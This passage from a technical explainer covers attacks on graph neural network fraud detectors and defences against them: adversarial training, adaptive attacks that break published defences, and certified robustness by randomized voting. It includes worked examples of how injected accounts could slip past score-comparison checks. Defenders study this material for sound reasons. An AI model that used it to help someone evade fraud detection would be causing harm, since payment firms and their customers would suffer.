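Adversarial training aims for parameters that work even on the worst graph an attacker could produce:

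```
choose parameters to minimise   the largest training error over all permitted graphs
```

Nobody can check every permitted graph, so the usual method attacks the current model, trains it on the result and repeats. Zheng and colleagues found that this also works when the training attacks inject new nodes. They tested a GAT on the network of 659,574 papers from KDD Cup 2020, with the test papers divided by number of links. The table shows accuracy in percent with no attack and under TDGIA:

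| Test papers | Ordinary GAT, no attack | Ordinary GAT, attacked | Adversarially trained GAT, no attack | Adversarially trained GAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest links | 59.88 | 42.40 | 59.67 | 59.54 |
| Middle group | 68.41 | 62.47 | 68.28 | 68.39 |
| Most links | 75.76 | 75.03 | 75.85 | 75.83 |
| All | 68.02 | 56.63 | 67.93 | 67.69 |

The training removed nearly all the damage and lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. It helped most on papers with few links, where the ordinary model was weakest. But Zheng and colleagues left the 5% of nodes with the fewest links out of the test groups because they were too easy to attack. On a payment platform, these would include many of the newest customers. The TDGIA attack also used a surrogate model to design its nodes and did not take the special training into account.

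Some earlier successes of adversarial training came from a flaw in the tests. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that researchers had let models see the clean test nodes during training. A defence could then score perfectly by storing the clean graph and ignoring every later change. A payment firm can't rely on a stored graph, because new customers keep arriving. On Cora, most of the benefit credited to adversarial training came from self-training, in which one model guesses the missing labels and a second model trains on the guesses.

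Gosch and colleagues tested on nodes that the model had never seen, and used a more flexible model that learns how much weight to give information from nodes one link away, two links away and so on. In one test on Cora-ML, an attack reduced this model's accuracy by only about a quarter as much as it did with standard training. Such a model can become robust by relying less on neighbours, but this could make it worse at classifying people whose own records contain little information.

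They also criticise the edge-change budgets in earlier work. On Cora-ML, changing 5% of the edges means 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six links. That is enough for an attacker to replace a node's whole neighbourhood many times over. A model trained to withstand such an attack may learn to discount good links. Their attack limits the changes around each node as well as the total.

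A defence that works well against attacks like those used in its training may not work as well against others. This caveat applies to MirGuard and to the traffic detector that Galli and colleagues trained on relocated flows.

### Checks after the score

Added links can't change the score from a second model that uses only an account's own record. Suppose the firm reviews any account whose scores from the two models differ by more than 0.1. In the payment example, three new accounts lower the graph score to 0.47 while the account's own risk stays at 0.6, so the firm reviews it. The check would also catch the dusted newcomer described earlier, whose own risk is 0.2 and whose graph score had risen to 0.5.

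Comparing the two models works less well against offenders with ordinary records, the people a graph is most useful for catching. For example, an account with a risk of 0.3 and four neighbours at 0.8 scores 0.55. Linking it to one new account with a risk of 0 lowers the score to 0.47, which would be enough without the second model, but the two models still disagree by 0.17. With three new accounts, the score falls to 0.38 and the gap to 0.08, so the account passes both checks.

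Honest customers lose out when they have unusual records but low-risk contacts. A customer with a risk of 0.6 whose neighbours average 0.1 correctly gets a graph score of 0.35, but the gap of 0.25 between the customer's own risk and the graph score would repeatedly send them to a reviewer.

Reviewers who see only flagged accounts will miss successful evasions, so a firm could also check a random sample of accounts that have recently dropped below the threshold. If it checks 5% of them, it has a 79% chance of examining at least one member of a group of 30, but only a 5% chance of examining a lone offender.

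### Why fixed attacks make defences look strong

Most tests of a defence use attacks designed against an undefended model, rather than adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These tests show only whether the defence stops the particular accounts, links or features that those attacks add. In the earlier example, the filter in the fraud detector PC-GNN stopped any number of new accounts with a risk of 0 but let through four with a risk of 0.15. The filter would get a perfect score in a test that used only zero-risk accounts.

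Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences by type. Before running any experiments, they chose seven that covered the main types, usually the most cited of each. They then designed an adaptive attack for each defence and measured accuracy across a range of attack budgets. In tests on the whole graph, they counted only accuracy above that of a network that ignores edges, because below that point the operator would do better not to use the graph.

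The adaptive attacks lowered this measure of robustness by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were little better. Some were easy to break. One defence removes links between nodes that share too few features. The researchers had a working attack on it in about half an hour, which considers only links that the filter will keep.

Another defence, SVD-GCN, took three days to break. It replaces the table of links with an approximation that keeps only the broadest patterns, assuming that an attacker's links don't fit them. Gradients through this step are unstable, so ordinary attacks fail and the defence seems strong. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the step with a simpler calculation of how well each possible link fits the broad patterns, which let their attack choose links that would survive the approximation. Changing 2% of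 the links brought SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24%.

These results may overstate the damage an outsider could do. The attacker knew the defended model's parameters and could delete links, which outsiders rarely can. Deletions were especially useful against the defences GNNGuard, Soft Median and GRAND. But the experiments changed only links between existing nodes, so the attacker couldn't choose features as someone opening new accounts can.

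The *Graph Robustness Benchmark* improved testing in 2021 by giving all attacks the same budgets and hiding the test nodes during training. Zheng and colleagues, who developed it, wrote that a general defence should keep some of its robustness even when attackers know about it. But Mujkanovic and colleagues note that the benchmark tested only attacks transferred from other models. In their own tests, the attack designed for a particular model was the most damaging in 15 of 16 cases.

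### What newer tests have found

Work since 2025 has mostly confirmed that weak defences can look strong when they are tested only against weak attacks. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses no gradients, so a defence can't stop it by making gradients unreliable. The attack runs the model on many possible sets of edge changes, combines parts of the most damaging sets, makes some random changes and repeats. On average, it reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack.

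Changing about 5% of the edges made many defended models less accurate than a network that ignores edges. The Soft Median stayed more accurate than that network until at least 20% of the edges were changed. Training on the new attack made models only slightly more robust.

An attack's details can matter as much as the idea behind it. On Cora-ML, with a 5% budget, the full attack program lowered accuracy to 52.95%, but a version without two of its refinements left it at 78.86%. A researcher who had tried only the simpler version might have concluded that this kind of search was harmless. The full version runs the model a great many times, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic for some attackers.

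*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports results that look more favourable to defences. Across several budgets, adding a defence reduced the average error rate under Nettack from 49.1% to 32.2% for evasion and from 53.6% to 23.56% for poisoning. But the benchmark deliberately excludes attacks designed to bypass a particular defence. Its high ranking for GNNGuard therefore applies to attackers who don't know GNNGuard is in use, while Mujkanovic and colleagues rated it lower against attackers who do.

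Two works from November 2026 account for adaptive attacks. *GPromptShield* (2026) argues that most defences fail because each relies on one property to tell false links from real ones, such as low similarity between the linked nodes, and an attacker can add false links that lack that property. It favours detectors that learn more generally what unusual links look like, though these still have to learn from examples of attacks.

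*RGDM* (2026) generates additional graph structure for training an existing robust model, SG-GSR. In its test, an attacker who knows about the method alters 25% of the edges in the final training graph, after the defence has run. RGDM still improved on SG-GSR alone by a statistically significant margin on every dataset. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness to the tested attacks at one budget, not as certification against every attack.

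### A guarantee from random votes

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, so it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at designing attacks. A simple certificate against node injection uses a vote over many random versions of the graph.

For each version of the graph, the firm drops each node independently with probability p. Dropping a node cuts all its links but keeps the account's own record. The model classifies the account in each version, and the firm uses the class with the most votes. If an attacker injects r nodes, the chance that a version drops all of them is p^r. In those versions, the votes are distributed as they would be without the attack.

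Let a be the top class's share of the votes on the clean graph, and b the share of the runner-up. In the worst case, every version that keeps an injected node votes for the runner-up. The top class still wins if

```
p^r × a  >  p^r × b + (1 − p^r)
```

Rearranging this gives

```
p^r × (1 + a − b)  >  1
```

With p = 0.9 and three injected nodes, p^r is 0.729, so the gap a − b must exceed 0.37. A vote of 70% to 30% is therefore safe, but one of 65% to 35% isn't. With seven injected nodes, p^r is 0.478 and the gap would have to exceed 1.09. The gap can't be larger than 1, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

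Lai and colleagues get further by limiting each injected node to τ links. If a version keeps an injected node, it may still drop everything that node links to. When only nodes are dropped, the chance that one injected node has no effect rises from p to

```
p + (1 − p) × p^τ
```

With p = 0.9 and five links, this is 0.959. The table shows how much the limit helps:

| Injected nodes | Gap needed, unlimited links | Gap needed, at most five links each |
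|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 7 | Impossible | 0.34 |
| 16 | Impossible | 0.95 |
| 17 | Impossible | Impossible |

Limiting how many links a new account may form would slow an attacker down and also strengthen a robustness certificate. Lai and colleagues also drop individual links at random, which lets them certify against more injected nodes.

### What certificates cost

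The guarantee comes from ignoring most of the graph. An account keeps a link only in versions that drop neither the account nor that neighbour. If each version drops accounts with probability p = 0.9, an account with four neighbours has at least one link in only 3.4% of versions. In the rest, the model classifies it from its own record alone.

This helps to explain Lai and colleagues' results for attacks after training. On Cora-ML without an attack, the voting model was 73.5% accurate, compared with 81.6% for a plain GCN. The voting model was certifiably correct on 72.9% of nodes against any ten injected nodes with up to five links each, so the guarantee lowered accuracy very little beyond that initial loss. Lai and colleagues reported only settings in which the voting model beat a network that ignores edges.

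To defend against attacks before training, the firm has to train a new model on each random version. Lai and colleagues get the best certificates against these attacks by leaving an account out of the vote whenever it has no links. The table shows results in percent for one such setting on Cora-ML, again using the attack by Chen and colleagues.

| Injected nodes | Certified accuracy | Voting model, actual attack | Undefended GCN, actual attack |
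|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 53.3 | 77.8 | 81.5 |
| 20 | 42.9 | 77.6 | 81.5 |
| 30 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 76.2 | 76.4 |

The undefended GCN did better than the certified model under every attack in the table. The certificate could still be useful, since a stronger attack might do far more damage to the GCN. But a firm that adopted the certified model would give up some accuracy now for protection against attacks that nobody has yet found. Another setting, which drops fewer nodes, lost only 0.6 points with 50 injected nodes and was the most accurate of all at that budget, but it couldn't certify any nodes against even ten injected nodes.

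The certificates for attacks before training also assume that the attacker at most doubles any node's links. The guarantee therefore allows for 40 false links for a customer who has 40, but only one for a customer who has one, so the people whose scores are easiest to change get the narrowest guarantee. When the vote is too close, the method abstains, and the firm has to decide how to treat the customer.

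Computation is another obstacle. Lai and colleagues used 100,000 random versions to defend against attacks after training and 1,000 newly trained models to defend against attacks before it. Weixin Pay's model takes up to three seconds to score a million users, so scoring its 498 million users 100,000 times could take more than four years.

*AGNNCert* (2025) replaces random sampling with a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns each node to one of several subgraphs. A node can send messages only in its own subgraph, so each injected node can change at most one subgraph's vote. Each changed vote narrows the gap between the leading class and the runner-up by up to two votes, so the prediction is safe against about half as many injected nodes as the gap. If 80 subgraphs vote one way and 20 the other, that is about 30 nodes, however many links each has. *Deterministic Certification of Graph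 Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* derives the same rule for attacks made before training. The guarantee holds with certainty instead of 99% confidence, but it too depends on separating an account from its neighbours. With 100 subgraphs, an account with four neighbours receives direct messages from them in at most four subgraphs.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) certifies many nodes together. Certificates for single nodes allow the attacker a different graph for each target, but a real attacker has to attack all the targets with the same injected nodes. Accounting for this raises the number of nodes the method can certify. The certificate gives only a minimum number of safe predictions, so a firm can learn from it that most of its accounts are safe without learning which ones.

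All of these certificates concern additions to the graph the firm starts with. If that graph already contains false accounts, the firm may certify a prediction that those accounts produced. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also showed that an attacker can attack the certificate itself. They changed edges in Cora-ML and reduced the share of nodes that a voting model could certify, while its accuracy stayed the same, so a firm that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed.
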